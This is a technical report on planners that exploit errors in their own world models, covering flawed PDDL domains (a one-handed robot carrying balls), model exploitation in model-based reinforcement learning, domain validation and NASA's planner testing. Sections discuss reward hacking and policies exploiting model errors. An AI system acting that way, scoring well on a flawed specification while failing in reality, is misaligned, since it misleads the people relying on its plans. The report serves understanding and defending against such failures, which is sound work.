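# Planners exploiting errors in their own world models

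## Planners, world models and what counts as exploiting an error

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal or earns a high score. It uses a world model, a description of what each action does, to predict the results of candidate plans and compare them without trying them out in the world. Where the model is wrong, the planner can choose a plan that succeeds in the model but fails when a robot or a person carries it out. Researchers who work with models learned from data call this model exploitation, but it can also happen with models that engineers write by hand.

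### Planning with a hand-written model

An engineer can write a world model by hand as a planning domain, which lists the facts that can be true or false and the actions that change them. The standard language for planning domains is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998, mainly for a planning competition. They intended it to express "only the physics of a domain" (*PDDL* manual), without advice on how to search.

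Here is one action for a robot with a single hand, simplified from examples in Robohub's *Task planning in robotics* and in lecture slides by Malte Helmert:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?item ?room)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty)
                     (robot-in ?room)
                     (item-in ?item ?room))
  :effect (and (holding ?item)
               (not (hand-empty))
               (not (item-in ?item ?room))))
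```

The words with question marks are variables, which the planner replaces with a particular item and room. The preconditions are facts that must be true before the robot may take the action. The action's one add effect, a fact it makes true, is that the robot now holds the item. The action also has two delete effects, marked "not", which are facts it makes false. All other facts stay the same.

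Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, give the definitions in terms of sets. A state s is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and any fact absent from the set counts as false. An action is applicable in s if s satisfies all its preconditions. Taking it produces the new state

s′ = (s \ delete effects) ∪ add effects.

A planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts the planner must make true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing the goal facts, with each action applicable in the state where it is taken.

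Suppose the robot has one hand and stands in a kitchen with a cup and a plate, and the goal is to hold both. The initial state contains hand-empty, so the robot can pick up the cup. That action deletes hand-empty, which makes picking up the plate inapplicable, and the planner correctly reports that no plan exists. If the line "(not (hand-empty))" is missing from the action, hand-empty remains true after the robot picks up the cup, so the model allows it to pick up the plate too. This two-step sequence meets every condition in the definition of a plan, so the planner is right by its own standard to return it, even though the real robot can't hold both objects.

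The same plan can be valid under one domain model and invalid under another. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses this to check a newly generated domain by replaying in it plans that are valid in a trusted reference domain. If a plan stops because an action is not applicable, or finishes without reaching the goal, the failure points to a fault in the generated domain.

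That test catches domains that are too strict. Bercher and colleagues distinguish models that rule out plans that would work in the real world from models that produce plans that would not. The first kind of mistake deprives the user of a good plan and may leave the planner with no plan, which someone is likely to notice. The kitchen example is of the second kind, where the domain is too permissive and the planner reports success. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) says that when a PDDL model allows an invalid plan, the actions up to the point of failure typically lack a precondition or an effect.

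### Learned models, policies and returns

Nobody can write down by hand exactly how a four-legged robot's joints will move when its motors push against loose gravel. For such systems engineers record many transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, and fit a function to them. The function is a dynamics model: given the current state and an action, it predicts the next state. A state is now usually a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, fit a neural network f̂ by minimizing the average squared error of its one-step predictions over the recorded data D:

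(1/|D|) Σ ‖s′ − f̂(s, a)‖².

Other dynamics models give a probability for each possible next state. Some first compress a camera image into a short list of numbers and predict the next list instead of the next image. *RENEW* (2026) applies the term "world model" to all of these.

A numerical reward usually takes the place of the goal. The reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and the return is the total over a run,

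r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or a probability for each action. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the division of labour this way: the reward function defines what an agent should do, and the learning algorithm determines how. A policy has two returns that matter here. Its predicted return is what it earns on average when the dynamics model supplies the next states, and its actual return is what it earns in the real environment. The optimizer sees the first and the user gets the second.

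The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that engineers fit a model to minimize prediction error, while the agent's objective is reward. A model may therefore be accurate on nearly all the data but badly wrong about the one manoeuvre that would earn the most reward.

There are two main ways to use a dynamics model. The first is to search with it at the moment of acting. The system in *Dream-MPC* (2026), for example, adjusts a short sequence of actions to raise the predicted return, carries out only the beginning of the sequence, observes the result and searches again. Engineers call this replanning, or model predictive control. The second is to train a policy on simulated experience and then let it act without any search. In an early example, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991, the learned model generates artificial transitions, and an ordinary learning algorithm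 treats them as extra data. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned imitation of a video game before moving it to the real game.

The two uses expose a system to model error at different times. A planner that searches as it acts encounters the model's errors at each decision, though it starts each search from a newly observed state. When the model is used to train a policy, its errors shape what the policy learns, and those effects remain after the model is no longer in use.

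### Errors in the model, the goal or the search program

A plan can fail or disappoint for reasons unrelated to the planner's model of what actions do. This report is about faults in that model, so a clear example of each kind of fault will help to tell them apart.

*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) gives an example of a wrong model of actions. In tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household, a language model wrote the PDDL files for a planner. One typical mistake was to leave out the precondition that the robot must be holding an object before putting it somewhere. Without that precondition, a planner may have the robot put down a cup it never picked up. Some runs succeeded despite such mistakes because no plan happened to depend on them.

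A planner with the wrong goal may model every action correctly and still plan for the wrong result. *UniDomain* (2025), which plans robot tasks from PDDL domains, gives the example of a reversed stacking order, where the user wants the red block on the blue one and the system plans for blue on red. Misread goals of all kinds accounted for 13.3% of its failures during planning. In a further 53.4%, the vision system got an object's position or identity wrong, so the planner began with an error about the initial state rather than about the effects of actions.

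A bug in the search program is different again. A planner that fails to check the preconditions of the final action might return "walk to the kitchen, pick up the cup" when the robot's hand is full, even though the domain requires the hand to be empty. The domain and the goal are correct, but the program has misapplied them.

One can usually tell these cases apart by checking the plan first against the domain and then against the world. If the plan breaks the domain's rules, the search has a bug. If it obeys the rules and starts from the true state but still fails when the robot carries it out, the model of actions is wrong. If it goes as predicted but the user is unhappy with the outcome, the specified goal was wrong.

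In reinforcement learning, where the planner maximizes reward, the counterpart of a wrong goal is reward hacking, in which the policy scores well on the stated reward but badly on what the designer wanted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, distinguishes reward hacking, which involves two reward functions in the same environment, from model exploitation, which involves two accounts of the dynamics with the same reward.

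The paper also proves that whenever a wrong dynamics model reverses the order of two policies, one can construct a wrong reward function that reverses the same two policies under the true dynamics. The converse does not hold. If two policies each repeat one fixed action forever, and the reward depends only on which action the agent takes, a wrong reward function can swap their order but a wrong dynamics model cannot, because what happens next never affects the reward. The two problems are therefore distinct, though results about one sometimes carry over to the other.

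### What "exploit" means here

A planner can exploit an error in its world model without intending to, even though the word "exploit" suggests intention. Suppose a route planner compares three ways across a town. The main road takes 12 minutes, and a lane through the park takes 7. The map puts the route over the bridge at 5, but the bridge closed last month. The planner chooses the bridge because it has the shortest predicted time. If the map had shown the closure, the planner would have chosen the park lane for the same reason. The search can't distinguish a real shortcut from an error, because both appear as good predicted results and the map lacks the one fact that would separate them.

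A very simple system can exploit errors in its world model. Ha and Schmidhuber describe their agent as "cheating" its world model and compare it to players who find exploits in video games. But the agent's controller was a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned using the total score from each simulated run. The controller had no representation of the real game to compare with the simulated one, so it could not have known that it was cheating.

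Not every error leads to exploitation, either. If the map understates every route by two minutes, the forecast is wrong but the choice is still right. An error matters when it reverses the order of two plans, so that the planner prefers the worse one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its formal definition on such reversals. Experimenters more often measure the gap between predicted and actual return, which is far easier to obtain. *Dream-MPC*, for example, reports small gaps on one simulated swing-up task and concludes that its policy may not exploit the model. That is reasonable evidence, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether a reversal has occurred. The map that is two minutes out on every route has a gap but no reversal, and a much smaller error could reverse the order of two nearly equal routes.

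### How the phrase arose

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the term "model exploitation" has no single origin in reinforcement learning. Older papers wrote of "model bias" and "compounding error", and the underlying concerns came from control theory. The paper traces the verb "exploit" to Schneider's 1996 paper *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, but Schneider used it in a different sense. He proposed that the controller's designer exploit the model's estimates of its own uncertainty to avoid accidents. His paper also describes the failure now called model exploitation, though not by that name. A controller that treated its learned model as correct crashed because the best path under the model strayed far from the data. Control theorists already had a remedy in mind, a "cautionary" term that makes a controller account for its model's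 uncertainty.

By 2018, papers had begun to describe the policy or controller as exploiting the model. Kurutach and colleagues wrote that the learned policy "tends to exploit regions where insufficient data is available", and gave "model bias" as the earlier name for the problem. They noted that the model's predictions could be wrong in the policy's favor. A month later, Ha and Schmidhuber described their world model as "exploitable by the controller". In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues put "model exploitation" in quotation marks and credited several recent papers with raising it as a primary challenge. Later papers dropped the quotation marks. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) calls model exploitation a "well-known challenge", and *RENEW* calls it the central vulnerability of reinforcement learning with learned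 models.

Other terms include "planner overfitting", for a planner that finds spurious shortcuts in a learned model, and the "sim-to-real gap", which roboticists use when a controller that worked in simulation fails on a physical machine. All of these terms come from work on learned models and simulators. Bercher and colleagues, writing about planning domains, simply refer to incorrect plans.

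## How missing constraints in hand-written planning domains become shortcuts

In the kitchen example, the real robot could not reach the goal, but the missing delete effect let the planner return a plan anyway. A forgotten line can also produce a faulty plan when the goal is reachable. The user expects a plan in that case, so the only sign of the error may be that the plan is shorter than it should be.

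### Carrying balls with one hand

Put the same one-handed robot in room A with n balls and ask it to take them all to room B. Planning researchers use a two-handed version of this task, Gripper, as a standard test domain. The robot has the pick-up action shown earlier and two more:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (robot-in ?from)
  :effect (and (robot-in ?to)
               (not (robot-in ?from))))

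(:action put-down
  :parameters (?item ?room)
  :precondition (and (holding ?item)
                     (robot-in ?room))
  :effect (and (item-in ?item ?room)
               (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?item))))
```

Every action has a weight of 1, so the optimal plan is the shortest. Moving n balls takes n pick-ups and n put-downs. The hand holds one ball at a time, so the robot has to cross from A to B n times and return n − 1 times. The shortest plan therefore has 2n + n + (n − 1) = 4n − 1 actions.

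Now suppose the author forgets the line "(not (hand-empty))" in pick-up. The model then lets the robot collect every ball, cross once and put them all down, which takes 2n + 1 actions. These are the cheapest plans for two and four balls:

```
Two balls, correct domain: 7 actions
  pick-up b1, move A B, put-down b1, move B A,
  pick-up b2, move A B, put-down b2

Two balls, flawed domain: 5 actions
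  pick-up b1, pick-up b2, move A B, put-down b1, put-down b2

Four balls, correct domain: 15 actions
  pick-up b1, move A B, put-down b1, move B A,
  pick-up b2, move A B, put-down b2, move B A,
  pick-up b3, move A B, put-down b3, move B A,
  pick-up b4, move A B, put-down b4

Four balls, flawed domain: 9 actions
  pick-up b1, pick-up b2, pick-up b3, pick-up b4, move A B,
  put-down b1, put-down b2, put-down b3, put-down b4
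```

The five-action plan fails at its second step, when the robot reaches for ball 2 while its only hand is holding ball 1. A reader who forgot the one-hand limit would probably approve the plan, since a person with a basket would do the job the same way.

With one ball, the planner produces the same three actions in both domains: pick up, move, put down. A test with one ball therefore can't reveal the fault, which appears only when there is a second ball to pick up with a hand that is already full. Small tests are still a good way to find an action that is too strict. A course page from Linköping University advises students whose planner finds no plan to try delivering a single crate, and then merely holding one.

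Forgetting a different line gives a different shortcut, or none:

| Line the author forgot | Cheapest plan for n balls | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4n − 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| pick-up makes hand-empty false | 2n + 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| move makes the old robot-in false | 2n + 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| put-down makes holding false | 3n | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| put-down requires holding | n + 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
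| pick-up makes the old item-in false | 4n − 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

If move leaves the old location true, the robot is in both rooms after one crossing. It can then pick up each ball in A and put it down in B without moving again. If put-down leaves "holding" true, the robot still counts as holding a ball after putting it down. In the shortest plan, it picks up a ball in A, puts it back, does the same with the next, and finally crosses to B and puts down balls that it left in A.

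If put-down doesn't require the robot to be holding the ball, the robot walks to B empty-handed and "puts down" every ball there. A language model made this omission in the ALFWorld household tasks. It is the only omission in the table that a test with one ball would expose.

The last omission leaves each ball in room A as well as in room B, but this does no harm here because the goal only requires the balls to be in B. According to *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, faults that have no effect at first may still show up later in execution. In the ball domain, that would happen if the next goal were to move the balls back to A and the new problem started from the state the model had predicted. The planner would return an empty plan, because the model still has the balls in A.

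### Why a missing constraint never raises the cost

Let D be a correct domain and D′ a copy in which the author left out some preconditions or delete effects. The add effects, costs, initial state and goal are the same in both. Assume that all preconditions and goals are positive, meaning that none of them requires a fact to be false. Then every plan that is valid in D is also valid in D′.

To see why, run the same plan in both domains. Call the states in D s₀, s₁, …, sₖ and the states in D′ t₀, t₁, …, tₖ. Each t contains every fact in the matching s:

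1. The initial states are equal, so s₀ ⊆ t₀.
2. Suppose sᵢ₋₁ ⊆ tᵢ₋₁. The next action is applicable in sᵢ₋₁, so its preconditions are all in sᵢ₋₁ and therefore in tᵢ₋₁. D′ asks for the same preconditions or fewer, so the action is applicable there too.
3. The action adds the same facts in both domains, and in D′ it deletes the same facts or fewer. Hence (sᵢ₋₁ \ del) ∪ add ⊆ (tᵢ₋₁ \ del′) ∪ add, which is to say sᵢ ⊆ tᵢ.
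4. The plan reaches the goal in D, so the goal facts are in sₖ and therefore in tₖ.

D′ thus keeps all of D's plans and may gain new ones. Adding plans can't raise the minimum cost, so c\*(D′) ≤ c\*(D), where c\* is the minimum plan cost.

*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) studies how to change a domain so that no plan can reach a forbidden state. It proves the same fact in terms of added restrictions, showing that adding preconditions, adding delete effects or removing add effects never makes a new plan valid. The paper states the result for plans that never revisit a state, but the argument works for all valid plans.

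If c\*(D′) is strictly lower than c\*(D), a planner that guarantees a lowest-cost plan is certain to return one that fails, because every plan that works in D has a cost of at least c\*(D) and so cannot be among the lowest-cost plans in D′. In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) use the term "negative plan" for a plan that is valid in the flawed domain but infeasible in the true one. With two balls, every plan that the real robot can carry out has at least seven actions, so any five-action plan must be negative.

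When the two costs are equal, the outcome depends on how the planner breaks ties. When D has no plan at all, as in the kitchen, any plan found in D′ is negative, whatever the planner's method.

The proof needs the assumption that preconditions are positive, because PDDL also allows negative ones such as "(not (hand-full))". In a domain written that way, pick-up adds the fact hand-full, so a missing add effect lets the robot carry everything at once. A missing delete effect in put-down would leave the hand full forever. The same physical constraint can be written in different parts of an action, so one can't tell from the kind of missing line alone whether the domain has become too permissive or too strict.

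### Errors that remove plans

In the original ball domain, suppose the author forgets to specify that put-down empties the hand. The first pick-up then occupies the hand permanently. A one-ball problem still takes three actions, so the smallest test again gives the right answer. With two balls, the planner finds no plan, and the author knows something is wrong because the task is clearly possible.

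*A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects*, by Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, gives an example of this kind from Barman, a benchmark in which a robot mixes drinks. Its clean-shot action cleans a used glass. If the domain's author omits the action's effect "(clean ?s)", the planner finds no plan for any task in which the robot must use a glass twice. Marking the glass as clean in the initial state doesn't fix this, because the glass gets dirty again.

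Some over-strict domains produce no such clear signal. Suppose the real robot has two hands, but the domain's author models only one. For two balls, the planner returns the seven-action plan when five actions would be enough. The robot carries it out successfully, so nobody has a reason to look at the domain.

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* distinguishes two ways a user finds out that a domain is faulty. Either the planner finds no plan, or it finds one that the user rejects or that fails when executed. In the first case the planner has already detected the problem, but in the second someone has to read the plan critically or try it.

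A plan may also fail at a later action than the one that contains the mistake. If the `move` action leaves the robot in both rooms in the model, the real robot fails when it tries to pick up a ball in room A while it is in room B, even though the pick-up action is correct.

An over-strict error and a permissive one can hide each other. If an author forgets all the effects on hand-empty, pick-up never occupies the hand and put-down never frees it. The missing add effect in put-down would by itself make the two-ball problem unsolvable. But the hand never becomes full, so the planner still returns the five-action plan.

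Checking that test problems have solutions therefore does little to reveal missing constraints, though it is sensible when designing a benchmark. In Parking, where cars may stand two deep at the curb but not three, the problems leave one curb space free, which according to *Competition Domains* "guarantees solvability". That guarantee would still hold if the domain lacked a precondition or a delete effect, because by the proof above such an omission can never make a solvable problem unsolvable.

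### Cheapest plan or first plan

An optimal planner searches until it can prove that no plan has a lower cost, while a satisficing planner accepts a plan that reaches the goal, often the first it finds. Both usually decide which states to examine next by using a heuristic, a quick estimate of the cost of getting from a state to the goal.

An optimal planner's heuristic affects how long the search takes but not the cost of the resulting plan. If the flawed domain allows a shortcut with a strictly lower cost than any legitimate plan, the planner will return such a shortcut whether its heuristic is good or poor.

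With a satisficing planner, the search order can determine whether the plan exploits a missing constraint. Suppose a depth-first planner in the flawed ball domain never revisits a state and always tries put-down first, then move, then pick-up. With two balls, it picks up ball 1 and crosses to B before it considers picking up ball 2. It ends with the seven-action plan, which works despite the flawed domain because the planner happens to try moving before picking up.

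Practical planners search with more guidance than that, and a common form of guidance favours the shortcut. Since the late 1990s, many planners have estimated the distance to the goal by ignoring delete effects. In this simplified problem, facts that become true stay true, so it is easier to solve than the real one and gives a usable estimate. It is also equivalent to a domain whose author forgot every delete effect.

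With four balls and a planner that computes this estimate exactly, the estimate starts at 9 in both the correct and the flawed domain, because without delete effects the robot can pick up all four balls, cross once and put them down. In the correct domain, the first pick-up lowers the estimate to 8. The robot then can't pick up a second ball, and crossing to B leaves the estimate at 8, so the search must continue through states that seem no better than the last.

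In the flawed domain, each of the four pick-ups lowers the estimate by 1, from 9 to 5. Crossing then lowers it to 4, and the four put-downs bring it to 0. Crossing early, with balls still to collect, never lowers it. A greedy planner, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, therefore follows the nine-action shortcut directly. The heuristic ignores the limit on the hand even in the correct domain, where only the delete effect keeps the search from following the shortcut. The flawed domain lacks that effect because its author left it out.

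Computing the estimate exactly is slow, so real planners approximate it. A planner using an approximation may send the robot across earlier, perhaps with two balls, but carrying two balls also exploits the fault.

A satisficing planner can also return negative plans that an optimal planner would never choose. In the last row of the table above, a ball that the robot has taken to B still counts as being in A, so the search could send the robot back to A to pick up the same ball again. This detour is impossible in reality and adds to the plan's cost even in the model, so an optimal planner leaves it out. Satisficing planners may therefore exploit any error they encounter during search, not just the cost-reducing errors that optimal planners are exposed to.

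Many satisficing planners keep looking for better plans after finding the first one, if they have time left. *Competition Domains* describes a domain about orders in which finding some plan is trivial but finding a good one is hard, so a planner that stops early gains little there. In a flawed domain, continued search can replace a working plan with a negative one. On the two-ball problem, a planner might find the seven-action plan first and later report the negative five-action plan as an improvement.

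### Documented cases

The ball domain is a constructed example. It is hard to find published cases from real domains that include the faulty action, the unintended plan and how someone noticed it. Reports of faulty actions are easier to find, but they tend to leave out the plan.

One example comes from TRAINS, a domain about moving goods by rail. *Accelerating Partial-Order Planners* describes a method that works out, before any planning, which objects could fill each variable of each action. Applying it to the first version of TRAINS showed that the engine variable in the action mv-engine could be filled by an orange, a banana or an orange-juice factory, because the domain's author had not required it to be an engine. A planner might therefore have sent oranges along the track without a locomotive. The paper reports no such plan, since the list of objects revealed the error first.

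Fox and Long (2011), in *The Automatic Inference of State Invariants in TIM*, explain when a missing type of this kind matters. They compare two actions: `drive`, which requires the vehicle to be fuelled, and `fly`, which requires only that the object be at some location. Leaving the type "rocket" out of `drive` slows the search somewhat but allows no false plans, because a package is never fuelled. Leaving "aircraft" out of `fly` allows plans in which packages fly by themselves. A type that rules out false plans is a precondition in another notation, so the proof above covers it.

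The move action in the ball domain has the same defect. It doesn't require the destination to be a room, so the model allows the robot to move into a ball. No short plan includes such a move, so the fault goes unnoticed.

Fox and Long use the fly action as an illustration, but they also report that their program, TIM, helped them find flaws in some published benchmark domains. TIM infers types and rules that always hold in a domain. If a domain mistakenly allows packages to fly, TIM lists them among the things that can fly, and the domain's author has to recognise the error.

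*Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) presents another tool that derives such rules, this time for domains whose actions have durations. In Rovers, a planning-competition domain about planetary exploration, a rover's store should always be either full or empty, but the tool failed to derive that rule. The paper traces the failure to the action *drop*, which was modelled incorrectly. A domain expert can notice the mistake because an expected rule is missing, again without needing to see a plan.

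The same paper cites earlier work showing that several temporal competition tasks contain bugs. It mentions that, as a result, planners take a long time to solve those tasks, if they solve them at all. These modelling errors hurt planners' performance, but that is not evidence that planners found false shortcuts.

A review by Vaquero, Silva and Beck, published in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling* (Barták, Fratini and colleagues, 2011), divides the design of a planning application into six phases. In the last phase, plan analysis, designers examine the generated plans and use what they learn to revise the requirements. The review also discusses itSIMPLE, a tool that supports this cycle from informal diagrams to the finished domain. Plan analysis ought to uncover missing constraints, but the review describes only the procedure and gives no worked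 example of finding one.

Research on repairing domains includes complete examples that researchers built for the purpose. Lin and colleagues inserted random errors into competition domains and designed special flaws for Gripper and BlocksWorld, a domain about stacking blocks. Pozanco and colleagues illustrate their method with an office workflow in which a client has raised concerns. A three-step plan submits the application, escalates it and then approves it directly, because the approval action doesn't require the client to be safe. These examples show that the mechanism works as the proof predicts, but they can't show how often domain authors make such mistakes.

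In robotics, negative plans may be too common for anyone to report as incidents. Lin and colleagues point out that robot domains are often abstractions that leave out whether the arm can physically make a movement. A task planner may therefore propose picking up an object that the arm can't reach. A separate motion planner checks each action and rejects the ones the robot can't perform. The engineers built this check because they knew from the start that the constraint was missing. No author could list everything that might prevent an action from working, a difficulty that John McCarthy named the qualification problem in 1977.

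Competitions are also a poor place to discover shortcuts, even in domains with known bugs, because the organizers check each submitted plan against the domain they published. If that domain lacks a constraint, a plan that violates the constraint still passes. When the score rewards low plan cost, that plan may beat one that would work.

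## Testing and verifying planning domains before plans are used

A plan validator is a program that checks whether a finished plan is valid in a given domain. Many researchers use VAL, which King's College London distributes as "The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL". *An Integrated Development Environment for Planning Domain Modeling* (2018) presents an editor with VAL built in and lists a domain, a problem and a plan as the three files VAL needs. VAL normally checks a plan against the same domain the planner used, so it would accept the impossible five-action plan from the flawed ball-carrying domain.

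VAL catches bugs in the search program. But that program changes little between applications, while each application needs its own domain. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) report in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that most errors are in the domains and that few tools exist to check them.

*Planning in the Wild* (2015) presents a set of PDDL editing tools that do not check for semantic errors. The paper calls this no real drawback because "planners will usually detect semantic errors". That is true of errors that leave a solvable task without a plan, but not of missing constraints.

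Finding a missing constraint requires a second source of information about the world, such as another domain. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool that proves whether two domains can solve the same problems for any set of objects. It took less than 43 seconds on every domain tested. The tool is useful when someone has rewritten or extended a trusted domain, or when a program has learned a copy of one. Someone writing a new domain usually has nothing to compare it with.

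The second source can also be a person who knows the task. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* suggests translating the domain into ordinary language for users to review. According to the paper, users are unlikely to find every error this way, because they may not think of a constraint until they see a plan that violates it.

### Testing the planner on Deep Space 1

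In May 1999, NASA software called Remote Agent operated the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for several days. Operators could give it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for most of a week, and its onboard planner would work out the activities needed to achieve them (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). Nobody could inspect a plan before the spacecraft carried it out, so the team tested the planner extensively on the ground. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe the tests in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*.

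The planner's domain, which was not written in PDDL, described activities with start and end times. Its constraints had the form "if activity A is in the plan, activity B must be too, at a stated time relative to A". For example, the spacecraft had to point the camera at an asteroid while photographing it. Without that constraint, the planner could have scheduled the photographs while the camera was pointing somewhere else.

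The planner could fail by running out of time before finding a plan, which the team called a convergence failure, or by returning an incorrect plan. A simple program detected convergence failures. To detect incorrect plans, the team had to check them against something other than the domain, since "there is little point in validating the model against itself".

They therefore wrote a small set of separate requirements in formal logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed an English version. A program called a test oracle then checked each generated plan against these requirements. It also converted the domain's own constraints into logic and checked each plan against those, which exposed plans where the search program had misapplied the domain. If a plan obeyed the domain but violated a requirement, either the domain or the requirement was wrong.

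#### Choosing the test cases

The team described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, including the start time of the plan, the state of the camera and the time a turn would take. They picked a few values for each but could not test every combination. Instead they chose cases so that every pair of values from two different parameters occurred together at least once. In this small illustration, three parameters with two values each have eight combinations, but four cases cover all the pairs:

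```
          Camera   Thrust   Turn
Case 1    off      low      short
Case 2    off      high     long
Case 3    ready    low      long
Case 4    ready    high     short
```

This is called all-pairs testing. The number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred cases are enough for 80 parameters. However, the method can miss bugs that depend on three values at once. In the illustration, none of the four cases would reveal a bug that appears only when the camera is ready, the thrust is high and the turn is long, although they include every pair of those values.

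All-pairs cases differ in many ways, which made failures hard to explain. The team therefore added an all-values set. They started with an input known to produce a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time until every value had appeared. If parameter i has vᵢ values, this takes 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases. When a case failed, the team knew which change had caused it.

Smith and colleagues list 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 cases for the planner's interfaces with other software. These add up to 267, though the paper gives the total as 289. A full round of testing took about six work-weeks, but running the cases and the oracle took only half a day. Updating and debugging the cases and tools took three weeks, largely because the domain and the other inputs kept changing. People spent most of the remaining time reviewing results and handling bug reports.

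#### What the tests found

The paper sorts the bugs by kind and by the tests that found them:

| Kind of bug | Found by all-values | Added by all-pairs | Both sets together | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 32 | 1 |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 42 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 28 | 24 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 129 | 64 |

The second column of numbers counts only bugs that the all-pairs set found and the all-values set missed, so it is not the total number of bugs the all-pairs set found. The last column includes the interface cases, as well as bugs that someone noticed by chance during development.

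Together, the two main sets found 88% of the convergence and correctness bugs but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. Changing one value at a time was enough to find most of these bugs. The all-pairs set helped most in finding convergence bugs, probably because a planner often fails to find a plan when several constraints interact.

There were 51 correctness bugs, which led to a wrong plan, and 33 convergence bugs, which led to no plan. Once the team had an independent oracle, they found more correctness bugs than convergence bugs. Correctness failures took two or three days per round to diagnose because the oracle identified the faulty part of the plan. Convergence failures took eight to ten days because someone had to study the search itself.

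The paper describes one bug that depended on three durations: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next period for navigation photographs, and the time needed to turn towards the first asteroid. All-pairs testing missed it, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software. The paper doesn't print any of the incorrect plans or count how many came from missing constraints.

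#### Doubts about coverage

Smith and colleagues had no objective measure of how reliable the tested planner was. A test engineer had chosen many of the parameter values by intuition, and they thought this had "undoubtedly left coverage gaps". The requirements might also have been incomplete, or their English versions might have differed from the logic. If the engineers and the domain's author had overlooked the same constraint, the oracle would have passed plans that violated it.

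The tests also focused on variations of two sets of goals the team expected to use in flight. Shortly before the experiment, they had to shorten the main set from six days to two and delete five goals. The paper contradicts itself about the result, saying in one place that the change exposed no new bugs and in another that the tighter schedule caused new convergence failures. Smith and colleagues estimated that all-pairs testing of the full range of goals would need only 175 cases to cover 140 parameters with three values each, but they were unsure whether it would catch enough bugs.

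They also proposed measuring how many of the domain's constraints a set of tests exercises. This would reveal constraints that no test had used, but not constraints that the author left out of the domain.

According to Smith and colleagues, the planner had no faults in flight. Bernard and colleagues mention a couple of bugs in Remote Agent as a whole during the experiment, which still met all its objectives.

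### Searching for a plan that breaks a rule

Tests examine a sample of plans, while a model checker tries to cover them all. The user states a property that should always hold, and the model checker searches for a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions that violates it. The newsletter Computer Things points out that this is mathematically the same problem as planning. If the property is that a goal can never be reached, any counterexample is a plan for reaching it.

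Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005), in *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, used the Spin model checker to look for undesirable plans in models written for spacecraft planners. One example had two activities that produced data, two that consumed it, and a buffer with room for four blocks. Spin checked whether every plan scheduled five data-producing activities, since a plan with fewer would waste resources and miss the mission's science goals. It found a sequence that scheduled both data-consuming activities first, when the buffer was empty and they could free no space. Four data-producing activities then filled the buffer, leaving no room for a fifth.

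Havelund, Groce and colleagues continued this work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*. They wrote a program that translates models for the planner on NASA's EO1 satellite into Spin's language. Engineers had tested such models by reading perhaps a hundred generated plans, whereas Spin could examine billions.

In a small example from their paper, a rover on another planet drills a hole, stores the results in a buffer and sends them to a spacecraft. Havelund and colleagues used Spin to check the claim that the rover could never finish sending data, expecting the counterexample to be a plan for doing so. In the plan Spin returned, the rover sent data before it had drilled anything. The sending activity reserved the buffer but did not require it to be full, an omission they then repaired.

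They added that requirement, along with an effect that empties the buffer afterwards, and Spin then found no plan. The rover started with 75 units of power and could recharge by 25. Drilling used 70 and sending used 30, leaving zero, but the model required at least 10 units to remain. The first error had hidden this second one by letting the rover send data without drilling. With 10 more units at the start and a larger battery, Spin returned a sensible plan in which the rover drilled, charged and then sent the data. A final search confirmed that the rover could no longer send data without drilling first.

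Havelund and colleagues call the example "rather artificial". They recognised the first error by comparing the plan with their informal idea of what the rover should do, as a careful reader of plans would. Once they had written that idea as a property, Spin could check it across the whole model. The translation preserves the order of events but not their lengths, so it would have been poorly suited to finding the Deep Space 1 bug that depended on three durations.

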